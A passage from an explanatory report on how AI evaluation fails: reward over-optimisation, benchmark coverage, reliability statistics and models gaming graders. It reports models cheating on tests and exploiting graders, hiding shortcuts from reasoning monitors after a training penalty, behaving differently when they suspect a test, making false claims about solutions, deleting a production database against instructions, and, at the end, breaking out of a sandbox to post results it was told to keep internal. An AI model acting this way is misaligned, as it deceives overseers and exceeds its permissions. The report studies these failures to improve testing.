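Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. The constant α reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Setting the slope to zero gives the position of the peak:

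α − β log *d* − β = 0, so *d* = e^(α/β − 1)

The gain falls to zero when log *d* equals α/β, which is *e* (about 2.7) times the peak distance. A model trained to that point is no better than the original by the gold standard, although its proxy score is higher than ever. For best-of-*n*, the formula is *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*), and the gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance.

Larger proxy models reached higher peaks and declined less steeply, but they still declined. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), they found no explicit law for its effect, so a developer can't use their formula to calculate how much extra data would postpone the decline.

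Over-optimisation also occurs without a reward model. Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's preferences, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. The formula from 2022 fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well as the formula. The evidence for a peak is therefore stronger than the evidence for the formula. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

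Developers also commonly penalise the language model for moving too far from the original, as measured by KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that this can fail when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. The language model can raise its average reward by producing outputs that the reward model mistakenly gives enormous scores, but so rarely that the KL divergence hardly changes.

Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture adversarial Goodhart, because their models were not powerful enough to manipulate a grader. They warned that their scaling laws might break down once models could.

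### Models that exploit the grader

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the intended task. By 2026 leading models were doing this in ordinary capability tests. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In some cases the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

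The model's time horizon then depended on how METR treated these attempts. R&D World reports the three results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |

METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success assumes that it could have. Leaving these attempts out avoids both problems, but it removed the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR adds that a test's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate depends on the test conditions as well as the model.

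All three calculations also depend on detecting the cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, refined it to reduce false alarms, and checked it against examples that people had found. AISI still treats the results as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some attempts. In one cybersecurity test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model tried so persistently to reach the evaluation's own systems that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage.

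For a buyer, a hacked benchmark has the same problem as a leaked one: the score no longer reflects the work. Writing new questions helps with leaked answers but does little about reward hacking if the new test has the same weaknesses. The tester has to repair the grader or read what the model did.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. When a model is about to take a shortcut, its reasoning often mentions it, so developers can use this text to detect reward hacking. But if they penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, they turn the measure into a target.

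In one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts reach the model's written reasoning, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

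If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the reasoning didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have recorded a slight improvement while the behaviour got worse, and a simple search for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

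In a comparable run where the penalty was prevented from affecting the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, although the runs were small and the effect in a full-sized model could be larger or smaller. Dragan and Popa cite this case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

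### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is meant to predict how a model will behave when nobody is testing it. If the model can tell when it is being tested, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The accompanying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

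The 96% figure doesn't mean that the model was sure it was being tested, or that it behaved differently as a result. Its significance also depends on how often the model suspects a test in real use. A model that was just as suspicious when working for customers couldn't reserve its good behaviour for evaluations.

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 tried to link the model's awareness of being tested to its behaviour. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored how much that awareness had influenced the model's actions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the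 model's behaviour.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. In each situation, an agent working on a long task met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests. The gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated what the test was for.

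Hsu and Arnesen then told the models that they were being evaluated, which made no significant difference to their success rates. Telling them the correct objective or an incorrect one moved those rates substantially in opposite directions. Performance may therefore depend more on what a model believes a test measures than on whether it recognises that it is being tested.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with a honeypot, a test environment that offers the model an easy opportunity to cheat. When peralice added a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, despite the apparent disagreement, because the added line also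 hinted at the objective.

peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The rest of the post gives another reason to be careful with honeypot scores. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across a whole set of honeypots, a third of the rate of the next most honest model. On a task from Terminal-Bench, it nevertheless exploited known weaknesses in the grading. It also made false claims about its solutions in some of the honeypots, which peralice at first mistook for errors by the grader. Fable 5.2's low cheating rate may thus say more about how easily it recognises honeypots than about its honesty elsewhere.

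### When optimisation helps

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and optimising a proxy often improves the goal as well. In the earlier table, expected quality rises until the score is about three standard deviations above average, even when the error is heavy-tailed. The gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments also rose before it fell. *Embedded Agency* similarly describes extremal Goodhart as a problem that typical outputs avoid and that appears when a system optimises too hard. After years of competition on ImageNet, the ranking of models largely held on the rebuilt test, which is encouraging.

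Stronger optimisation pressure can also be safe, depending on how the error is distributed. If the error is normally distributed, quality rises without limit along with the score, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* identifies cases in which a reward with a mild enough flaw still leads to ever better outcomes.

Optimisation is also more likely to help when the proxy causes the goal. Suppose a firm rates a coding assistant by how often its programs run without crashing. A program has to run before anyone can use it, so fixing the causes of crashes makes the assistant more useful. This causal link protects the firm against causal Goodhart but not against the other mechanisms. For example, an empty program never crashes, so a model optimised hard enough for this score might learn to write programs that do very little.

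Developers can't tell from the proxy score alone when to stop optimising, because it keeps rising after quality has started to fall. Gao and colleagues could see where quality peaked only because they had a gold score that wasn't used in training. A developer needs a similar check, such as a sample of answers that people judge and that the model never trains on. This check becomes somewhat less reliable if the developer repeatedly uses it to decide which version to keep, so it also needs new questions from time to time.

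## Why easily checked tasks attract most of the effort

Asking people to judge a model's answers costs far more than running a program, and this difference affects which abilities developers work on. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had studied the same problem in ordinary jobs. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), they asked how an employer should pay someone who does several kinds of work when the employer can measure only some of them. Like Campbell, they mention school tests, noting that critics of paying teachers by their pupils' scores feared teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

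### Two kinds of work that compete

Suppose an AI company divides its effort between *a*, work that a program can grade, and *b*, work that calls for judgment. In a simplified version of Holmström and Milgrom's model, its cost is:

cost = (*a*² + *b*²)/2 + *ab*/2

The squared terms make each extra unit of work more expensive than the last. The final term makes the two kinds of work compete, because engineers and computers that are busy with one aren't available for the other. The company earns *r* for each unit of *a* and 1 for each unit of *b*. Its profit is highest when the next unit of each would cost exactly what it earns:

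*r* = *a* + *b*/2

1 = *b* + *a*/2

Solving these two equations gives:

*a* = (4/3)(*r* − 1/2)

*b* = (4/3)(1 − *r*/2)

A higher reward for *a* therefore reduces *b*, even though the reward for *b* is unchanged. The table shows the effect when a unit of *b* is worth three times as much to customers as a unit of *a*.

| Reward for *a* | Reward for *b* | *a* | *b* | Value to customers (*a* + 3*b*) | Company's cost |
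|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.8 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 1.63 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 4.80 | 2.16 |

When the reward for *a* rises from 1 to 1.8, *b* falls by four-fifths and customers get a fifth less value. The company still has good reason to shift its effort, because its profit rises from 0.67 to 1.63.

Cutting the reward for *a* to 0.5 would stop that work completely, and customers would be better off than at the start. In Holmström and Milgrom's fuller model, an employer likewise sometimes does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus for the measurable part of the job. Rewarding *b* as strongly as *a* works better still in this example, but requires a way to measure *b*. Holmström and Milgrom also considered giving the two kinds of work to different employees, so that the tasks no longer compete for one person's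 attention.

With these costs, a higher reward for *a* lowers the total value only if *b* is worth more than twice as much as *a*. If *b* is worth less than that, customers gain from the shift toward *a*.

### From a cheap grader to a headline

In AI development, easy grading increases the reward for working on a task at several stages. It first makes the task convenient for a benchmark. SWE-bench, for example, includes only code changes that came with tests. Developers can then use the same kind of grader to score a model's attempts in reinforcement learning. Training improves the model on those tasks, and the developer reports the higher score in its launch announcement, which gives rivals a reason to train for the same tasks.

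The difference in cost is largest in training. Suppose a training run needs a million scored attempts. If a program takes ten seconds to score each one, a thousand machines can finish in under three hours. If experts paid $50 an hour spend half an hour on each one, the scoring costs $25 million and occupies about 250 people for a year. Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

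Some companies, including Mercor, treat the step from benchmark to training as a business plan. Mercor sells evaluations and training data built on the work of human experts. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), the Mercor chief executive's funding announcement, describes an industry playbook in which a company starts with public evaluations, then trains an existing model further to cut costs, and finally trains models for its customers.

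There is some evidence that AI progress has sped up where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies had explicitly targeted both fields, and a program can easily check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

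Epoch AI found no comparable acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems without external tools. A program grades that test too, so automatic grading may not be enough to speed up progress unless developers also train for that type of task. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on this setup, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

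AI companies also have reasons to concentrate on code besides ease of grading. Programmers are expensive and buy a lot of software, and better coding models help the companies with their own research. A company might have concentrated on code even if it were as hard to grade as legal advice.

### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* measures how much of the economy AI benchmarks cover by comparing 29 of them with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O*NET lists 18,797 tasks across 923 occupations, including 22 for lawyers, such as drafting legal documents and supervising assistants. A language model matched each benchmark question to any number of these tasks. Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five questions matched it, and an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks was.

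Only 924 tasks (4.9%) and 208 occupations (22.5%) met this standard. Covered occupations had between four and five covered tasks on average, while a typical occupation has about 20 tasks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. The map covers 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations and 9 of 62 in education and libraries.

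Mercor has a commercial interest in finding gaps, because it sells the evaluations that would fill them. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, partly to expand that business. The list of 29 includes its own APEX benchmarks, the only ones on which it checked the language model's matches against human experts' matches. Mercor calls the results provisional and acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is. The list leaves out saturated benchmarks and benchmarks that consist only of questions, so the 90% figure doesn't mean that nobody has tested AI on the work.

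But the map probably understates the concentration on software. Mercor limited the number of benchmarks for each family of jobs, largely because popular benchmarks contain so much software engineering and research. A random sample of popular benchmarks would presumably have been even more lopsided.

Mercor did not record how easy each task is to grade, so the map can't show that easy grading caused the pattern. Mercor also found that benchmarks were more likely to cover tasks from occupations with a larger total wage bill, which suggests another cause. The benchmarks cover many of the lawyers' tasks that AI could help with, but hardly any tasks of legal secretaries or court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed to AI. A clerk's records are probably no harder to check than a lawyer's advice, so market size explains the difference better than ease of grading does. In the model, a larger market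 would raise the reward for a task, as easy grading does.

An equivalent academic study would help separate Mercor's findings from its interests. The method of matching questions to O*NET tasks comes from Wang and colleagues' academic work, so outsiders can repeat the exercise with a different list of benchmarks. They would still depend on O*NET, which is incomplete. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026) describes a Stanford Digital Economy Lab working paper in which researchers used workers' accounts of their days to list the tasks in six occupations and found 79 that O*NET lacks, or about 13 per occupation. Benchmark coverage would be even lower if the benchmarks miss those tasks too. The workers' accounts were also incomplete, matching only 75% of the tasks that O*NET lists for those occupations.

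### METR's tests of judgment

Models have also become better at checkable work than at work that calls for judgment, according to several of METR's evaluations. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that AI agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting an existing program or finding security flaws. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. Difficulty of grading doesn't explain all of these weaknesses. A stealth exercise, for example, may be easy to grade because a tester can see whether a guard caught the agent.

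In June, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. When a program grades a task, whoever wrote the program has already decided how to measure success and which information matters, so the model doesn't have to.

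METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, but limited the claim to verifiable tasks. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

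METR added more judgment tasks in its November 2026 update. According to the update's full title, the abilities that matter for AI research are "improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". In one task, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Faisal reports that the staff considered none of them good enough to use. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

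Staff ratings of the models' ability to design evaluations still rose over the year, from "clearly below the bar" for every model to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5. The higher rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was usable, unless the bar was lower than the standard for actual use. Either way, someone who looked only at whether METR adopted a design would have seen no change.

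These results are less precise than METR's measurements of software work because there are only a few judgment tasks and most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. Matt Putz of METR, who worked on the update with Kinniment and colleagues, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are much harder to study and quantify. Measurability bias therefore makes it harder to measure the size of its own effects.

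One way to measure judgment is to compare a model's ratings with people's. METR (2026) took this approach in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which included Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Once people have rated the arguments, a program can do the comparison in seconds. But the score measures agreement with the raters, so a model that spotted a flaw they had all missed would lose marks.

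### Which properties of a task matter

If checkability explains why AI agents do well on some tasks and badly on others, checkable tasks should be easier for them than other tasks of the same length. A researcher tested this on METR's time-horizon tasks and found little support for the checkability explanation or for several other popular ones.

The researcher compared each model's results with the predictions of its time-horizon curve:

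surprise = actual success rate − predicted success rate

For example, if a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds in seven of eight attempts at a two-hour task, the surprise is 0.875 − 0.5 = 0.375, so the task is unusually easy for that model. The researcher averaged this figure over two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6).

GPT-5.4 then examined each task with the tools an agent would have and answered about 25 yes-or-no questions about it. These included whether an agent could check its exact score easily and as often as it liked, whether small changes would produce small gains, and whether the task was close to what companies probably use in training. The researcher had named the three most promising combinations of properties before running the full analysis. All three had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one effect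 was in the opposite direction from the one expected. In a longer list of properties, only one was statistically significant, and only barely, on one of three measures. That property was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew.

The researcher still believes that AI agents are much stronger on some kinds of tasks than on others, and blames the limits of the data for the weak result. A program can grade every task in METR's suite, so the analysis compared checkable tasks with slightly more checkable ones. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of who plays best among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall. The measurements were also rough, since GPT-5.4 may have misjudged some properties, and METR gives an agent zero for cheating on a task it might have been able to solve honestly.

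Checkable tasks are also the ones that companies train on, so it is hard to tell why agents do well on them. METR has speculated that agents do better on MirrorCode, another coding benchmark, than on its own suite because MirrorCode has precise, checkable specifications, because companies already train on similar tasks, or both. An analyst could separate the two explanations by testing agents on kinds of checkable tasks that no company has trained on. If agents did well on those too, checking would help them directly, probably by letting them test and fix a solution before submitting it.

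### Automated researchers and research taste

AI agents have already done useful work in alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes work at Anthropic in which agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

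Models have done much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of safety proposals. The best model chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. A model that guesses would average 50%, with a standard error of about 5.2 points. The best model was more than three standard errors below the human estimate, so it fairly clearly did worse than people. But it was less than two standard errors above 50%, so it is unclear whether it had any skill at the task.

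Newer models did no better in a November rerun. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, 2026) found two of them near chance and one below it. This counts against the idea that research taste improves automatically as models get better at everything else. It doesn't show that judgment has got worse, because with so few pairs, a score slightly below 50% can easily be bad luck.

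Feedback is probably one reason for the contrast. An agent trying to reduce sycophancy can change the training, measure how often the model still flatters users, and try again. Many of its ideas can fail, as long as it recognises the good one when the rate of flattery falls. A model comparing two proposals has no such measure, and the true answer may take years to emerge. Even people agreed with the experts' labels only about three-quarters of the time, so some of the difficulty is in the question itself.

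The comparison is not controlled, however, because the automated researchers had to produce methods and could try more than once, whereas models tested on TASTE choose once between other people's ideas. A better test would give the same models pairs of proposals that researchers could carry out within weeks, record the models' choices, and then see which proposals worked. The automated researchers' results on the ten failures are also only as reliable as the tests used to measure them. An agent that lowers a sycophancy score may have made the model less sycophantic, or it may have taught the model to flatter in ways the test doesn't detect.

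### Do gains on checkable tasks transfer?

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, doubts that any of this will hold AI back for long and argues that critics confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. Todd finds rapid progress almost everywhere, including on LMCA, and estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is harder to check. Todd also thinks that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks, but accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast.

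In the economic model, this kind of transfer would change the sign of the final term. If progress on *a* makes *b* cheaper instead of more expensive, the cost becomes:

cost = (*a*² + *b*²)/2 − *ab*/2

The company then chooses *b* = (4/3)(1 + *r*/2). Raising *r* from 1 to 1.8 now increases *b* from 2 to 2.53, so a company that cared only about judgment would still welcome the extra reward for checkable work. Both effects can operate at once, and the disagreement is about which is larger. Time that staff spend on coding tasks can't go to other work, but a model that has learned to plan a program may also have learned something about planning a study.

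The improvement in METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations supports Todd's view. Desai and colleagues provide weaker support with their finding that benchmarks for different capabilities rank models in much the same order. If training on code helped only with code, a company that specialised in it should rank high on some benchmarks and low on others. However, the rankings may be similar because all the leading companies work on many abilities at once, and Desai and colleagues also found that a shared scoring format accounts for some of the agreement.

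Other evidence suggests transfer is limited. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on reworded benchmark questions, it improved on unseen questions from the same benchmark but not on a related test. Newer models showed no improvement in the TASTE rerun. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on the more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

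The two sides could accept all of this evidence and still make different predictions, because it is mostly about how good models are today, while Todd's argument is about how fast they are improving. A constant delay can look like a very large gap. If the length of checkable tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a two-year delay means the judgment tasks they can handle are only about a hundredth as long. If both kinds of work improve at the same rate, the delay stays at two years and the gap soon stops mattering for any given task. If judgment improves at half the rate, the delay grows by six months every year. Telling these cases apart requires repeated measurements on the same judgment tasks, and METR has so far made too few to establish a trend.

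### Making judgment gradable

How easily a task can be checked depends partly on how much effort someone has put into checking it. Todd calls verifiability a matter of degree, and expects the standard training methods to work on less verifiable tasks too, only more slowly. One common way to make a task easier to check is to have an expert write a rubric, a list of specific things a good answer should contain. A person or a language model then marks each item separately, which is easier than giving an overall verdict and allows partial credit.

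One small experiment illustrates the advantage. A researcher asked 12 models, spanning about three years of progress, to reproduce a published AI safety experiment. In the original study, two programs argued about which digit a picture showed, and a judge that could see only six pixels chose the winner. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each attempt met.

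Until GPT-5, almost every attempt failed to work, so a pass-or-fail score made the ability seem to appear suddenly. But the number of requirements that models met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Some later failures came from very small errors, such as a missing minus sign that turned the contest into cooperation in a few otherwise correct programs. The researcher adds that in 2023 the task would have looked impossible to grade automatically, because the attempts were so poor that a grader could hardly have told them apart. Some work that seems uncheckable today may only be too hard for current models.

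That is one task, and a favourable one. The original experiment dates from 2018, so models may have seen descriptions of it in training, and the researcher knew exactly what a correct version looked like. Nobody has that knowledge for an unanswered research question. An expert can require a proposal to state a hypothesis, include a control group and estimate its costs, but a dull proposal can do all of these. TASTE tries to measure whether the question is worth asking, and experts often disagree about that.

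A rubric also becomes a target once a developer trains on it. Suppose it covers ten qualities of a good medical answer but omits an eleventh, such as noticing that the patient has asked the wrong question. Training will reward the ten and may crowd out the eleventh, just as a higher reward for *a* crowded out *b*. The developer can add the missing item once someone notices it, but a program that marks only the first ten can't detect the omission.

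## How averages hide rare failures

Even if a benchmark covers the right kinds of work and grades them correctly, a system can score well on average and still fail badly in tail cases, which are rare situations that barely affect the average but may account for much of the harm. Averages hide these failures because the test may include too few rare situations, usually counts trivial and grave errors equally, and often allows only one attempt at each task.

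### Too few rare cases

Suppose a dangerous situation comes up once in every 10,000 uses of a product. A benchmark of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from real use has only about a 10% chance of including it. If it appears, failing it lowers the score by a tenth of a percentage point. In a million uses, the situation will come up about 100 times.

Even a perfect score leaves room for rare failures. If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that a clean record allows, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

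(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that their outcomes are independent. A tester learns much less from a thousand rewordings of the same request than from a thousand unrelated requests, because a system that handles one wording will probably handle most of the others.

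### Equal weight for unequal errors

Two customer-service agents that each complete 990 of 1,000 requests both score 99%, even if one agent's failures do far more harm. Suppose the first agent wrongly declined ten requests, which customers can submit again. The second wrongly declined nine and deleted a customer's records while handling the tenth.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They define safety narrowly, as how often an agent breaks operating rules and how much harm results, and report it separately from their overall reliability score. They do this because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

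### One attempt per task

Small error rates also add up over a long job. If a job has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right with an independent probability of 99%, it completes the whole job without an error only 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). To complete 99% of such jobs without an error, it would need to get each step right about 99.99% of the time. Real agents can do better than this because they often notice and repair their mistakes, but some mistakes can't be undone, such as an error in an email that a customer has already read.

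Testers can measure consistency directly by giving an agent the same task several times. If *p* is its chance of success on a particular task, two measures summarise *k* independent attempts:

pass@*k* = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = average over tasks of *p*^*k*

The first is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once, and the second is the share that it solves every time. Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on both:

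| Agent | One attempt | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 80% of tasks, never the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Solves every task 80% of the time | 80% | 99.2% | 51.2% |

A firm can learn which tasks to give the first agent. The second might fail any task on any day, so someone has to check all its work. The second agent may still be the better choice if checking takes little effort, as with code that has good tests, because it can retry the tasks it fails.

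*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund, changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. The agent talks to a customer or employee, played by a language model, who reveals some details only when asked. A program then checks the company's records, and the agent passes only if it made every required change and no others. Each model attempted each task 20 times.

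| Model | Average success | Success in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by nine points on average but by 30 points on consistent success. If Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row, so it must be highly dependable on roughly half the tasks and much less so on the rest. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, so it can solve most of them, but it seldom solves the same task every time.

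Twenty successes in a row on a single task do not prove that an agent is almost perfectly reliable, because they are compatible at 95% confidence with a success rate as low as 86%. Three in a row are compatible with a rate as low as 37%. Similarly, an agent that has never solved a task in testing may still have some chance of solving it, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out.

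Inconsistency can do more harm when the work involves other people. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a job for one working day in a simulated organisation, where language models played its colleagues. The benchmark has 100 tasks, with 566 checks in total on what the agent must or must not do, and an agent passes a task only if it passes all of its checks. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at its highest reasoning effort, solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. Among the 94 tasks with three graded runs, it solved 84.0% at least once but 50.0% in all three runs.

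In one task, the agent manages a television schedule and has to move an advertiser's programme. It did everything correctly on one of its three runs. On the other two, it offered the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it, and on one it later tried to withdraw the offer. The agent solved 32 tasks on some runs but not all. In 16 of those tasks, it did something it was supposed to avoid on at least one failing run.

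The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, so the 50% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary office work. Professionals working without an AI assistant also did poorly, passing every check on only 6.2% of their workdays, but they were new to the company and worked against a clock running at eight times normal speed.

The gap also appears in programming. On the coding tasks in *SWE Atlas* (2026), many models succeeded in all three attempts only a third to a half as often as they succeeded in at least one.

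Rabanser and colleagues examined whether newer models are closing the gap. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They combined measures of consistency, how well an agent copes with faults and rewordings, and how accurately it estimates its own chance of success into one score. That score rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the general-assistant tasks, even though accuracy had improved a great deal. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but an agent that always fails also gets a perfect score for consistency.

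### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A test in which nothing goes wrong can still contain information about rare failures, because a model's responses to the same query vary. A model that refuses a harmful request might comply once in 10,000 tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by sampling many responses, or calculate the probability of one particular response directly from the model.

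Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method concentrates on those. It first converts each probability *p* into a score, then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

score = −log(−log *p*)

log(share of queries with at least this score) = *a* × score + *b*

Extending the line to a share of one in 100,000 gives a forecast for the worst query among 100,000. Suppose the line gives a probability of 0.01% for the worst query in 100 and 0.1% for the worst in 1,000. The forecast is then about 0.56% for the worst in 10,000 and about 2.1% for the worst in 100,000. Someone who found that last query and repeated it 50 times would more likely than not see the failure at least once.

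To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. This happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the most extreme ones.

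The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so large relative errors are easier to tolerate. In a smaller but more realistic test, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method correctly predicted whether the worst query would work on more than half of attempts 75% of the time.

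A forecast based on ten data points is noisy, and the test sample may be too small to show how extreme values are distributed. The forecast also depends on future queries resembling the test queries, but attackers adapt and users find new applications. Testers must also specify the behaviour in advance, so they can't use the method to forecast a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

### The model that OpenAI paused

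OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such failures in a model that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry and was designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not captured.

In one case, staff tested the model on the NanoGPT Speedrun, a model-training competition, and told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the competition's instructions, which asked for a submission on GitHub. A sandbox, an isolated environment meant to prevent outside access, blocked the submission, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its results. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

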